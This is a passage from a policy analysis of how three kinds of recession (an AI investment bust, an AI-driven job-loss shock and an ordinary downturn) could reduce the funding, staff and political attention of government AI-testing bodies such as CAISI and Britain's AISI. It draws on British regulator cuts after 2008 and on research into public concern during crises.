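Cook and Citrini's disagreement about prices matters more to a government. Citrini expects prices to fall, and Cook worries that they will rise. Which happens depends on what the owners of AI do with their gains. If they save the money, total spending drops, the economy has unused capacity, and the central bank can cut interest rates as usual. If they spend it, for example on more data centers, total spending stays high, and rate cuts would add to inflation. So far the owners have spent heavily. *Fed Governor Says AI Investment Pushes Up Prices* describes other remarks in which Cook called AI-related demand a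 contributor to inflation risk and favored holding rates steady. If many people lost their jobs while spending stayed that high, a government would pay high interest on its debt as its unemployment costs grew.

Citrini's scenario also changes halfway through from a job-loss shock to a financial crash, so an analyst should not use it to estimate either one alone.

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short public statement signed by more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. Two days later nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists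 issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right.

The breadth is impressive, but the text achieves it partly by omitting specifics. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without naming any. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic at the time, argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that waiting for certainty means acting too late.

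In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, written for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Basharzad (2026) replies that every prediction in the statement contains the word "could". Basharzad quotes the Stanford economist John Cochrane as saying that AI shows up everywhere except in productivity and labor statistics. Basharzad blames Britain's weak youth employment on payroll taxes, sickness benefits and minimum wages, and concludes that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread harm.

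Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) cites a June *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth.

Basharzad is right that a forecast is not an observation, and an analyst should label a job-loss shock as a possibility. But the advice to wait is weaker for oversight than for labor policy. Congress can extend unemployment benefits after people lose their jobs, as it has in past recessions, but it cannot go back and test a dangerous model before its release if a company released it while testers were missing.

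### What a job-loss shock does to tax and power

Tax revenue would probably drop first, as wages shrank, and recover only if lawmakers changed the tax code.

Workers would be angrier here than in a bust and would blame AI directly, since they would know what had replaced them. Their anger would also last longer, because with output rising there would be no point at which the trouble was officially over.

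AI developers would gain wealth and bargaining power, because they would hold what the government most needed, namely growth, taxable profits and the tools that other industries had come to depend on. Their unpopularity would be the main counterweight, and oversight would get stronger or weaker depending on how far politicians acted on it. Companies with plenty of cash can also hire away the government's testers more easily, just when the government can least afford to match their pay.

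### An ordinary recession

The economy can also shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England's report describes one possible cause at length. The conflict in the Middle East has disrupted energy markets and supply chains, energy prices have risen since July, and interest rates have risen with them. In the United States, CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the stall in hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

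In this case jobs and tax revenue fall together, as they do in most recessions. Interest rate cuts should help, unless the cause is something like an oil shock, which raises prices and unemployment at once. The public blames the current government, high prices or a foreign war, and AI companies get a smaller share of the blame.

The effect on developers is harder to predict. Customers with smaller budgets may cancel subscriptions, or they may buy more AI to employ fewer people. There are hints of both motives in November's layoffs. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, attributes the rise to some companies "responding to economic conditions" and others reorganizing around automation.

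An ordinary recession might draw the least attention to AI, even though it would be the mildest crisis for the AI industry. Ministers would be busy, voters would have no particular reason to ask about frontier models, and development would continue. The two AI-caused crises would at least put AI companies in the news.

It could also turn into a bust. Higher interest rates make the hyperscalers' borrowing more expensive, and their borrowing may be pushing up rates worldwide, the Bank of England says. The Bank is more worried that several weak points could fail at the same time.

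### The readings in December 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the government lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000. Unemployment was 4.0 percent. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) repeats the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of payrolls as "essentially unchanged", which is fair in an economy with roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

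*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey 2026) reports that private employers added 6,000 jobs while governments cut 12,000. Manufacturing grew by 13,000 jobs with help from AI investment, so for the moment the AI boom is creating some of the jobs that a bust would destroy. The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong", but unemployment fell partly because 178,000 people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could understate a job-loss shock for some time. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so workers may be getting angrier even without a recession.

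Output grew fast in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent according to the government's revised estimate of November 25. Productivity, or output per hour, was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth ought to be rising.

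Labor's share of income is the best indicator of a job-loss shock. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out most earnings of the self-employed, so it is lower than the figure of around 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues use. A falling share doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because strong profits in any industry would also lower it.

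Layoffs are the most widely quoted evidence and among the least reliable. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced cuts in November, up 71 percent from October (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same data. From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which is 21 percent of all announced cuts but less than one payroll job in a thousand.

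The monthly figure rose more than sixteenfold from October, which suggests that a few large employers can move it. An employer may also blame AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) made a similar complaint in October, when wider labor data did not support employers' claims. The count can also miss real effects, because a company that stops hiring graduates announces no layoffs. Total announced cuts in the first eleven months were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025.

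Output is growing at over 4 percent, so these readings do not show a recession, AI-caused or otherwise. The falling labor share and the shrinking labor force are reasons to keep watching for a job-loss shock, and the hyperscalers' debt is a reason to watch for a bust.

### Telling the cases apart

When a downturn comes, the order of events will help an analyst classify it. In a bust, lending to data centers and orders for chips fall before employment does. In a job-loss shock, unemployment rises while output and output per hour keep growing. In an ordinary recession, output falls while data center construction holds up, at least for the first few months. The analyst should wait for a second or third month of data before deciding, because November's revisions alone removed 78,000 jobs from the record.

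Until then, it makes sense to work through the bust first, because its size is the easiest to estimate from published debts and spending plans. The job-loss shock deserves as much care, since AI development would continue at full speed during it. In the table, a plus means the quantity rises, a minus means it falls, and a question mark means it could do either.

| Effect | Investment bust | Job-loss shock | Ordinary recession |
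|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | − | − | − |
| Total output | − | + | − |
| Tax revenue | − | − at first, then ? | − |
| Public anger at AI companies | + | + (strongest) | little change |
| Wealth of AI developers | − | + | ? |
| Bargaining power of AI developers | ? | + | ? |

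## Estimating the loss of money and staff

A recession takes time to affect a testing body's budget. Tax revenue falls first because people earn and spend less. At about the same time, government spending rises without a vote as laid-off workers claim unemployment insurance, food aid and public health coverage. The government borrows the difference, and if lenders grow nervous it also pays more interest. Politicians cut the budgets they set each year only later, when they decide that the debt has grown too large.

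The budgets Congress sets each year, excluding defense, make up only about a seventh of US federal spending. CAISI's $10 million comes out of that seventh, as does funding for national parks and cancer research. Pensions, health programs and interest are paid automatically. One extra percentage point of interest on a federal debt of roughly $30 trillion would eventually cost $300 billion a year, 30,000 times what Congress gives CAISI.

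After the financial crisis of 2008, budget cuts took years to arrive. The American recession ended in June 2009, but Congress didn't cap yearly budgets until August 2011, and across-the-board cuts began in March 2013. The British government acted sooner, announcing deep cuts in October 2010 that ran for most of the decade. But during the recession, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspects British workplaces, grew from 3,591 staff in April 2009 to 3,702 a year later, according to its annual report for 2009-10.

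If a recession starts in the spring of 2027 and Congress keeps to the earlier timetable, the caps would arrive around the end of 2030. That is two years after the latest date by which AI companies expect to have handed their research over to AI. If the safety-research window is that short, formal budget cuts would come too late to matter much, and the drain view would have to rest on quicker losses, such as hiring freezes and funding increases that Congress never approves.

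Bond markets can force a government to tighten its budget sooner. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Its borrowing costs jumped, and within a month a new chancellor had reversed most of the plan. With bond yields high again, AISI could face cuts within months of a crash. CAISI would probably have longer, because investors are more willing to lend to the United States.

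### When income moves from wages to capital

A job-loss shock would also damage public finances by reducing tax revenue. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Part of the income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so taxes on wages probably provide about two-thirds of the total. The corporate income tax brings in around a tenth.

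If a dollar of wages yields 30 cents in tax and a dollar of profit yields 20 cents, the government loses $10 billion in revenue when AI moves $100 billion from workers to shareholders. To break even, it would need profits to rise by $150 billion for every $100 billion of lost wages, and by more if it also pays unemployment benefits. The growth that Barak hopes for could supply the extra profit, but only if that growth is large and taxable.

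The 20-cent figure may be too high. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that frontier developers are multinationals whose main assets are digital. Such companies can transfer ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries and report their profits there.

Irwin and colleagues also use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor could raise, as a share of national output:

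(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. With ε at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling is 46 percent of output when labor receives 60 percent of income, 40 percent when it receives half, and 18 percent when it receives a fifth. No government today taxes labor near the ceiling, so the early losses would come from the shrinking base. A government could offset some of them by raising rates, but that option disappears as α approaches 1.

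Economists and lawyers have proposed several replacements, and Irwin and colleagues rate them on how easily a tax authority could audit them and how much they might discourage innovation.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Ease of audit | Risk to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher corporation tax | all company profits | high | high |
| Automation levy | layoffs caused by automation | low | medium |
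| Lost deductions | investment in automation, which companies could no longer deduct | low | medium |
| Payroll tax reform | labor, but less heavily compared with machines | high | medium |
| Capital gains or wealth tax | the owners who profit from automation | medium | medium |
| FLOP tax | each arithmetic step a chip performs for AI | high | high |
| Token tax | each unit of text an AI model handles | high | low |

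The ratings come from advocates of the last option, so the "low" in the bottom row deserves some suspicion. Language models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and AI companies already bill customers by the token. Under the proposal, a 10 percent tax would add ten cents to each dollar of tokens. The cloud company running the model would collect the tax. It would first try to verify the token count from outside, then use an average rate for that kind of model, and as a last resort inspect the model's workings. Because the tax applies where the customer is, a country without an AI industry would also receive revenue.

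Irwin and colleagues would apply the token tax only to final consumers and exempt purchases by businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. This exemption would leave a large gap in tax revenue. If an insurer replaced a thousand claims clerks with AI, the government would lose the clerks' payroll taxes and collect no token tax on the AI.

The sums are also small for now. At July 2026 levels, a 10 percent tax on all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, including business sales, would raise about $10 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of federal revenue. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines would escape the tax unless auditors solved a technical problem that Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved. The big cloud companies that would collect the tax also invest in the developers or are developers themselves.

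A tax authority can raise an existing rate within months, but a new tax needs definitions, auditors and software. In the first two years of a job-loss shock, a government would therefore depend on the taxes it already has. Higher corporation tax is the most realistic of the seven options in that period, despite its long-run faults.

### What Britain's regulators lost

The British cuts after 2010 are the best available natural experiment because they affected many inspecting bodies at once and there are years of accounts to study. Between 2009-10 and 2016-17, the real funding of ten national regulators fell by an average of 50 percent and their full-time staff by 30 percent. Natural England, which advises on conservation, lost 66 percent of its funding. These figures come from Unchecked, a coalition that campaigns for more enforcement, so they need to be verified. Its analysis appears in DeSmog's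 *Environmental Enforcement Agencies Have Been Crippled by Austerity*.

TruePublica's *The Austerity Enforcement Gap*, which reprints part of Unchecked's briefing, specifies that the 50 percent covers funding for the regulators' "environmental and social protection work", which is only part of their budgets. The Environment Agency, for example, also builds flood defenses. The same caution applies to the 62 percent fall in the Agency's budget reported by IEMA, a professional body backing the campaign.

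The HSE's government grant was £239 million in 2009-10, according to the National Audit Office's *The Health and Safety Executive's work in Scotland* (2011). HSE's accounts for 2016-17 record £138.2 million from its parent department, a fall of 42 percent in cash. Prices rose by about 12 percent in between, so the real fall was about 48 percent, which is close to Unchecked's average.

Trade unions often quote a different fall in HSE's funding, from £231 million to £123 million over the ten years to 2019-20. The official baseline is £239 million, and HSE planned in its 2015-16 accounts for £128.4 million in 2019-20. Both pairs of figures give a cash fall of 46 or 47 percent.

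The staff figure is less reliable. The HSE went from 3,702 people in April 2010 to 2,576 in March 2016, a 30 percent fall that matches Unchecked's average. But about 460 people left in April 2014 because the government moved the HSE's nuclear inspectors to a new, separate regulator, where they went on inspecting nuclear sites. The nuclear team had just over 300 members in 2010 and grew afterwards, so the like-for-like fall was between a fifth and a quarter.

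The HSE lost nearly half its grant but less than a quarter of its staff, because it could save money in other ways and charge companies more. Moving its headquarters from London to Merseyside and reorganizing its offices was expected to save £56 million over ten years, and it also held down pay. Staff outside the inspecting and professional grades fell from 660 to 360. The number of frontline inspectors fell from 1,342 to 979, but about 235 of them had moved to the nuclear regulator. Excluding those, the number fell by a little over a tenth.

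The number of inspections fell further than the number of inspectors. *Covid at Work*, a set of academic slides by Tombs, puts the drop in inspections by the HSE's field division at 38 percent between 2010 and 2019. Prohibition notices, which order a company to stop dangerous work, halved between 2010 and 2020. Policy was partly responsible. Members of the trade union Prospect who work at the HSE told a parliamentary inquiry that a ministerial statement in 2011 ended inspections in many sectors that ministers classed as low risk.

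Local councils had worse staff losses. From 2009-10 to 2016-17, the number of health and safety inspectors they employed fell by 48 percent and the number of environmental health officers by a third, according to the Local Government Association's *Lack of capacity*. Councils have no national profile to protect, and they can spread a cut over many small teams that get little outside attention.

The recession may not explain all of these losses. Unchecked's founder, Emma Rose, told DeSmog that the erosion came "not by accident, but by design" and served a deregulatory agenda. If Rose is right, some of the cuts would have happened in good times, though the crisis still mattered because it gave ministers a reason for cuts that voters accepted. The British figures are therefore better treated as the most a testing body might lose when a fiscal squeeze coincides with a hostile government, rather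 than as the effect of a recession alone. CAISI could plausibly face both, since its troubles in 2026 were political.

The effects also lasted. The HSE's funding recovered to £185 million in 2022, but its duties had grown after Brexit, and O'Neill (2023) estimates in *Sorry State*, an article in a campaigning magazine on workplace safety, that real funding was still 43 percent below 2010. In Prospect's evidence, an employee of Britain's medicines regulator described a stream of experienced experts leaving and new graduates taking most of their posts, because the regulator couldn't afford experienced people. Natural England's deputy chief executive told the House of Lords that the people it hired when money returned were "not necessarily as expert" as those it had lost. In January 2026, the National Audit Office's *Environmental regulation* still found shortages of key skills at the Environment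 Agency and Natural England, partly because private employers pay more.

The National Audit Office reports that earlier decisions to cut certain inspections and local officers did not always account for the total cost, including the cost of cleaning up pollution later. There may be no equivalent way to repair harm caused by a frontier model.

### Regulators of the industry that takes the blame

Financial regulators' budgets, by contrast, grew. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American share markets, rose by 46 percent between 2008 and 2013, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reform the Securities and Exchange Commission*, which argues that the SEC has enough money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller body, gained responsibility for a market in complex financial contracts that had helped to cause the crash. Its budget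 rose from about $110 million in 2008 to about $205 million in 2012. In Britain, spending on financial supervision also rose after 2008, and in 2013 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority replaced the Financial Services Authority.

This suggests that in a crisis, the regulator of the industry people blame grows while other regulators shrink. Britain allows a fair comparison because its financial regulators grew and its Health and Safety Executive (HSE) shrank in the same years, under the same ministers.

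Another explanation is that governments gain little by cutting financial regulators, because levies on banks and investment firms pay for regulation in Britain and fees on share trading offset the SEC's budget. We can separate the two explanations by looking at tax-funded regulators in fields where there was someone to blame. The CFTC, which Congress funds from general revenue, is one of these, and it still grew.

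The Environment Agency's environment protection grant fell from £152 million in 2010-11 to £70 million in 2018-19. After public anger about sewage in rivers turned on the water companies, the grant rose to £142 million in the latest year covered by East Devon Watch's *Funds for river pollution worse than a decade ago* (2023), a repost of a report in The Times. That was still well below the 2010-11 level after inflation. Estimates of the cut depend heavily on the end year. For example, The Independent's *Environment Agency funding cut by 50% over past decade* cites a union analysis in which the government's grant for environmental protection was down 56 percent in real terms.

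Agencies do seem to get more money after being blamed, even without fees, but they get it late. The SEC's *Frequently Requested FOIA Document* (2009) lists 3,851 staff in 2005 and 3,465 in 2007, a cut of 10 percent during the boom in reckless lending. For 2010, after the crash, the president requested 3,692, which was still fewer than in 2005.

The effect of a crisis on frontier AI oversight would depend on what the public blamed the industry for. In an investment bust, the public would mostly blame the people who lent and borrowed too much. Congress would give money to the agencies that supervise private credit and company accounts, not to a center that tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon. In a job-loss shock, public anger at AI would be more likely to help the center, but the natural response is to fund benefits and retraining. In an ordinary recession, CAISI would be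 in the HSE's position.

If an AI system caused serious harm in the same year as a slump, however, the rule predicts that the testers would grow rapidly. An analyst should therefore estimate the change in funding separately with and without such an accident, because funding would probably rise with one and fall without one.

### How many people a cut would cost

At the Institute for Progress's cost of $350,000 per technical employee, a center with a $10 million budget would lose about three employees to a 10 percent cut and about 14 to a 50 percent cut. This assumes that the center takes the whole cut from posts and protects its spending on computing, contracts and overheads. If it cuts all spending by the same percentage, the full cost of $454,000 per post applies, and the losses are about two and 11.

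| Change in yearly money | Money lost | Posts lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent cut to $10 million | $1 million | 2 to 3 |
| 50 percent cut to $10 million | $5 million | 11 to 14 |
| $10 million again, instead of the $27 million the president requested | $17 million | about 37 |
| $10 million, instead of $84 million for a fully equipped center | $74 million | about 163 |

A center of about 22 people that lost 14 would have eight left. The HSE's staff fell half as fast as its money, but CAISSI would probably lose a larger share of its staff for the same proportional cut. The HSE had offices to vacate and hundreds of support staff to lose. By IFP's ratios, about three-quarters of CAISSI's spending goes on its people, so there is little else to cut. Very small teams also lose expertise in whole subjects when a few people leave. If only two people understand how to test a model's knowledge of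 dangerous biology and both leave, that testing stops, even if 20 colleagues remain.

The losses in the two lower rows are much larger than those in the upper rows, and they require no cut. Congress only has to repeat last year's budget, as it tends to do when it is busy or divided. Nobody announces these losses or sends employees dismissal notices.

The center might never have received $84 million even without the crisis. An analyst can account for this by multiplying the funding gap by how much the crisis reduced the chance of full funding. If that chance was 20 percent before the crisis and zero afterwards, the expected loss is about $15 million a year, three times the loss from a 50 percent budget cut. If the crisis lowers the chance by more than about 7 percentage points, the expected loss from missed growth is larger than the loss from halving the budget.

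These probabilities are guesses, but 7 percent is a modest figure given that the president has requested a large increase and a leading supporter in Congress thinks the center needs even more.

A hiring freeze can do as much damage as a large cut while leaving the budget untouched. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, a plausible assumption for young experts with good outside offers, a center of 22 people has about 18 after one year of a freeze and 14 after two. Losing those eight people is equivalent to a budget cut of more than a third. Because a freeze takes effect at once while a cut waits for the next budget, freezes and budgets carried over from the previous year could do more harm in the first two years of a crisis than any decision to cut. An agency can also lose the use of its staff when managers lend them to an emergency.

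Britain's AISI, at £66 million a year, already has most of the funding growth that CAISI lacks, so its main risk is an actual cut. A cut as deep as the HSE's would take more than £30 million a year from it, several times CAISI's appropriation, and would undo most of its lead over CAISI. AISI also depends on funding from a Treasury that has cut inspectorates this deeply before.

Cutting either body would hardly help the public finances. The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, or some $220,000 a second. CAISSI's $10 million equals about 45 seconds of that spending, and the cost of a fully equipped center would equal a little over six minutes.

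A small budget does little to protect a program from cuts. Governments usually close a deficit by setting a percentage cut or freezing all hiring and leaving agencies to apply it, rather than by weighing each program's value against the money saved. The across-the-board US cuts of 2013 reduced most annually funded domestic programs by about 5 percent, regardless of their purpose. A small budget helps only if someone with influence asks for an exemption, and a center with an acting director is poorly placed to ask.

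### Could a slump make hiring easier?

Recessions also help public employers recruit, because they make workers' alternatives worse. The clearest evidence comes from schools. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers*, by the economists Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West, studied about 33,000 Florida teachers and compared those who started work during recessions with those who started in better times. The recession recruits were more effective at raising pupils' test scores, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in math, and the difference was still measurable years later. The likely reason is that able graduates who would otherwise have gone into business became teachers.

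In the year to March 2010, with British unemployment high, the HSE met most of its recruitment needs. It hired 248 people, including 48 trainee inspectors and 75 specialists in fields such as nuclear and mechanical engineering. This was before the spending review. A slump can bring a short period, perhaps a year or two, when good people are available and the regulator still has money to hire them.

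AI testers are a harder case than teachers because the pay gap is much wider. Experienced researchers at frontier companies often earn several times the federal maximum of $195,200, much of it in shares. A researcher might earn $1 million a year, with $350,000 in salary and the rest in stock. If the stock fell by 80 percent, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, the researcher's pay would drop to $480,000, from about five times the federal maximum to about two and a half times.

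Layoffs would help the government recruit AI researchers more than lower pay in the industry would, because a researcher whose company has failed would no longer have to give up $480,000 in pay. An investment bust is therefore the one crisis in which the government could plausibly hire first-rate AI testers, provided that it had vacancies, money and no hiring freeze in the months when those people were looking for work. Federal hiring takes months, and longer where the work needs a security clearance. Smaller developers and AI startups would probably fail first, so more of the available researchers would come from them than from Google DeepMind.

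Some people take a pay cut to work in government even without a recession, as the strength of CAISI's present staff suggests. But the supply of such people is limited, and they are also the most likely to leave if the government stops them from publishing or ignores their findings.

A job-loss shock would leave ordinary software engineers, analysts and lawyers looking for work, and a testing body needs them to build its tools, run its tests and write up the results. But thriving AI companies would compete with the center for the best researchers. The center could fill most of its vacancies and still lack the few people who can tell whether a test measures what it is meant to. Total headcount would not reveal this shortage, so an analyst assessing this case should count senior researchers separately.

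## Estimating the loss of attention

A testing body could keep its budget and staff through a crisis while senior officials have no time to read its reports. To estimate that loss, an analyst has to separate three things that are often called attention. Worry is how serious people think a threat is. Talk is how much they search for it, post about it and hear about it in the news. Official time is the hours that ministers, legislators and senior officials spend on it. The three can move in different directions in the same month, and oversight depends most directly on official time.

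### Why official time runs short

A government deals with thousands of issues at once by giving each to specialists, but its leaders cannot work that way. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, describe a "bottleneck of attention" that arises because people can think hard about only a few things at a time. Presidencies and parliaments have the same limit because people run them. Most issues stay with a small community of officials, committee staff and lobbyists, who make minor adjustments from year to year. Large changes need the president, Congress or the courts, which take up any one issue only occasionally. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the move from handling many issues at once to deciding one of them the "serial shift". Decisions on the other issues are delayed until it ends.

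Losing political leaders' attention would harm some oversight bodies more than others. Testers can keep working for months without a minister's help, but only leaders can appoint a director, approve a larger budget or pass a law. CAISI needs all three. The EU AI Office already has its legal powers, so it could lose less, though commissioners would still need the time and nerve to order a company to withdraw a model during a slump.

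A warning also has to be stronger to get a busy government's attention. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the same signal can lead to action when few issues compete for leaders' time and to nothing when many do. Had Claude Mythos been released during a week of bank failures, the response might have been a memo instead of a White House task force. Neglected problems then build up until leaders return to them and often overreact, so policy tends to stay the same for years and then change abruptly.

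People are also bad at weighing one threat against another. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after September 11, 2001 than in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from moving money from counterterrorism to traffic safety. A minister weighing a million layoffs against a test result about a model's knowledge of viruses faces a harder comparison, because the harm from the model may never happen.

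Neglect can also be hard to notice. In its summary of the same two scholars' later work, the Comparative Agendas Project, a research network, describes a "paradox of search" in which policymakers who do not look for problems will not find the ones they need to address. If testing slows because leaders have lost interest, they will see fewer alarming results, and the lack of bad news will make their neglect look sensible.

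Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, measured how leaders' priorities crowd each other out. They took about 50,000 statements from the annual speeches in which governments set out their plans, such as the American State of the Union address. The speeches came from six countries and mostly covered the postwar decades up to the mid-2000s. The team sorted the statements into 19 topics and calculated how evenly each speech spread across them:

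H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the speech on topic i. H is zero if one topic fills the speech and 2.94 if all 19 get equal shares. The American average was 2.12.

Speeches covered fewer topics when leaders said more about the economy, defense, foreign affairs or the running of government. Leaders discussed other subjects, including science and technology, when they said less about those four. Which party governed made almost no difference. The effect of the economy was moderate. When its share of a speech rose by 20 percentage points, H fell by about 0.11, or a third of the standard deviation among American speeches.

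Part of this is arithmetic, because once a topic takes up more than about an eighth of a typical speech, giving it more space concentrates the speech, provided the other topics shrink in proportion. The defense result also disappears without the American data. Speeches record what leaders announce, which may differ from how they spend their time.

Still, Jennings and colleagues found that the four core subjects took space from other topics, not from each other. Officials can treat AI as either technology policy or defense, among other subjects. In a slump, it would probably lose its place as technology policy but might keep it as defense, and CAISI's taskforce on national security testing is a reason to treat it as defense. But defense officials care most about hacking and weapons, so they would have less reason to ask whether a model deceives its developers.

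### What the 2008 recession did to climate concern

Public opinion affects how leaders use their time, especially when voters are angry. If a recession made the public forget about a long-term danger, politicians would find it easier to forget too. Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that concern about one threat falls when concern about another rises.

Climate change is the best-studied case. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 71 to 57 percent between April 2008 and October 2009, and the share who called it a very serious problem fell from 44 to 35 percent. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010) used three datasets to examine whether unemployment was responsible.

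| What they measured | Data | Effect of one more point of unemployment | Significant after controlling for changes common to all places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | weekly Google searches by state, 2004 to 2010 | searches for "global warming" down 0.05 standard deviations | yes |
| Belief | two national surveys, October 2008 and the winter of 2009-10 | 3.4 percentage points fewer people think warming is happening | no |
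| Priority | 11 surveys in California, 2008 and 2009 | about 0.4 points fewer people name the environment as the top issue | no |

The first design compared each state with itself over time and removed the effect of anything that touched all states in a given month, such as a heat wave or a film about the climate. As searches for "global warming" fell, searches for "unemployment" rose by about the same amount. The drop was larger in states that leaned Democratic, perhaps because Republicans were less concerned to begin with.

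In the national surveys, support for Congress doing more about global warming also fell as state unemployment rose, by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each additional percentage point of unemployment. The California surveys asked nearly 23,000 people to name the state's most important issue. A rise in unemployment of about three percentage points halved the predicted share choosing the environment, from 1.4 to 0.7 percent, and raised the share choosing jobs from 9.8 to 13.2 percent.

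The last column of the table is the weak point. Average unemployment in the national sample rose from 6.3 to 9.9 percent between the two surveys. If belief falls 3.4 points for each point of unemployment, that rise predicts a fall of about 12 points, close to the 14 that Pew recorded. But if the analysis does not separate unemployment from everything else that changed over those months, the estimated effect of unemployment will include most of the national fall. When Kahn and Kotchen controlled for those other changes, the effect was still negative but no longer significant. They thought too little variation between states remained to measure it. Another possibility is that something other than unemployment changed people's minds.

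European evidence supports the economic explanation. *Declining public concern about climate change* finds that concern fell more in countries where unemployment rose more. It also finds that unemployment explains the decline better than negative news coverage, partisanship or recent weather.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's program on climate communication, and the political scientist Matto Mildenberger re-interviewed the same Americans after the recession and found that changes in their climate beliefs followed political cues more closely than local economic conditions. E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* reports that Leiserowitz expected climate attitudes to hold steady in the next downturn, even as voters turned their attention to the economy.

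Opponents of California's climate law put a measure on the ballot that would have suspended it until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent. Voters rejected the measure in November 2010 by about three to two, although unemployment was above 12 percent and very few Californians called the environment their top issue.

### Worry held up during the pandemic

COVID-19 provided a cleaner test because it arrived suddenly and had nothing to do with the climate debate. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The same people answered both times, so a change in the sample could not explain any difference between the two surveys.

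Concern about climate change barely changed. The team found no significant difference on three of four questions about its seriousness. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more likely to believe that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

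Over the same period, the share of British tweets with a location that contained the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. Anyone judging by Twitter alone would have concluded that public concern about climate change had fallen sharply.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020. School strikes, a new emissions law and news of Australian wildfires might also have raised concern during those 14 months and hidden any loss caused by the pandemic.

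Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. An earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reported that people who grew more worried about COVID-19 also grew more worried about climate change and terrorism. Psychologists call this spread of fear from one thing to others affect generalization.

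The drop in discussion may also fade. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* finds that between 2019 and 2021, people tweeted less about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) finds that those tweets also expressed less fear when cases surged, which supports the idea of a finite pool of worry. That link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

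### Support for doing something about it

People can stay worried about a danger and still object to paying for it. Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, asked Americans and Canadians to choose between pairs of COVID-19 relief packages whose contents and cost varied at random. Adding the most popular climate measures raised support by about 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada, even when the greener package was several times more expensive.

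The team also followed a panel of Canadians from December 2019 to May 2020 and found that people in places with more COVID-19 did not lose interest in climate change. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study could only detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, and in half of the places fewer than one person in a thousand had caught the virus by May 2020. The study also compared places with more and fewer cases, so it would have missed any drop in concern about climate change that was the same across Canada. Kahn and Kotchen's use of surveys has the opposite problem, because they attribute every nationwide change to unemployment.

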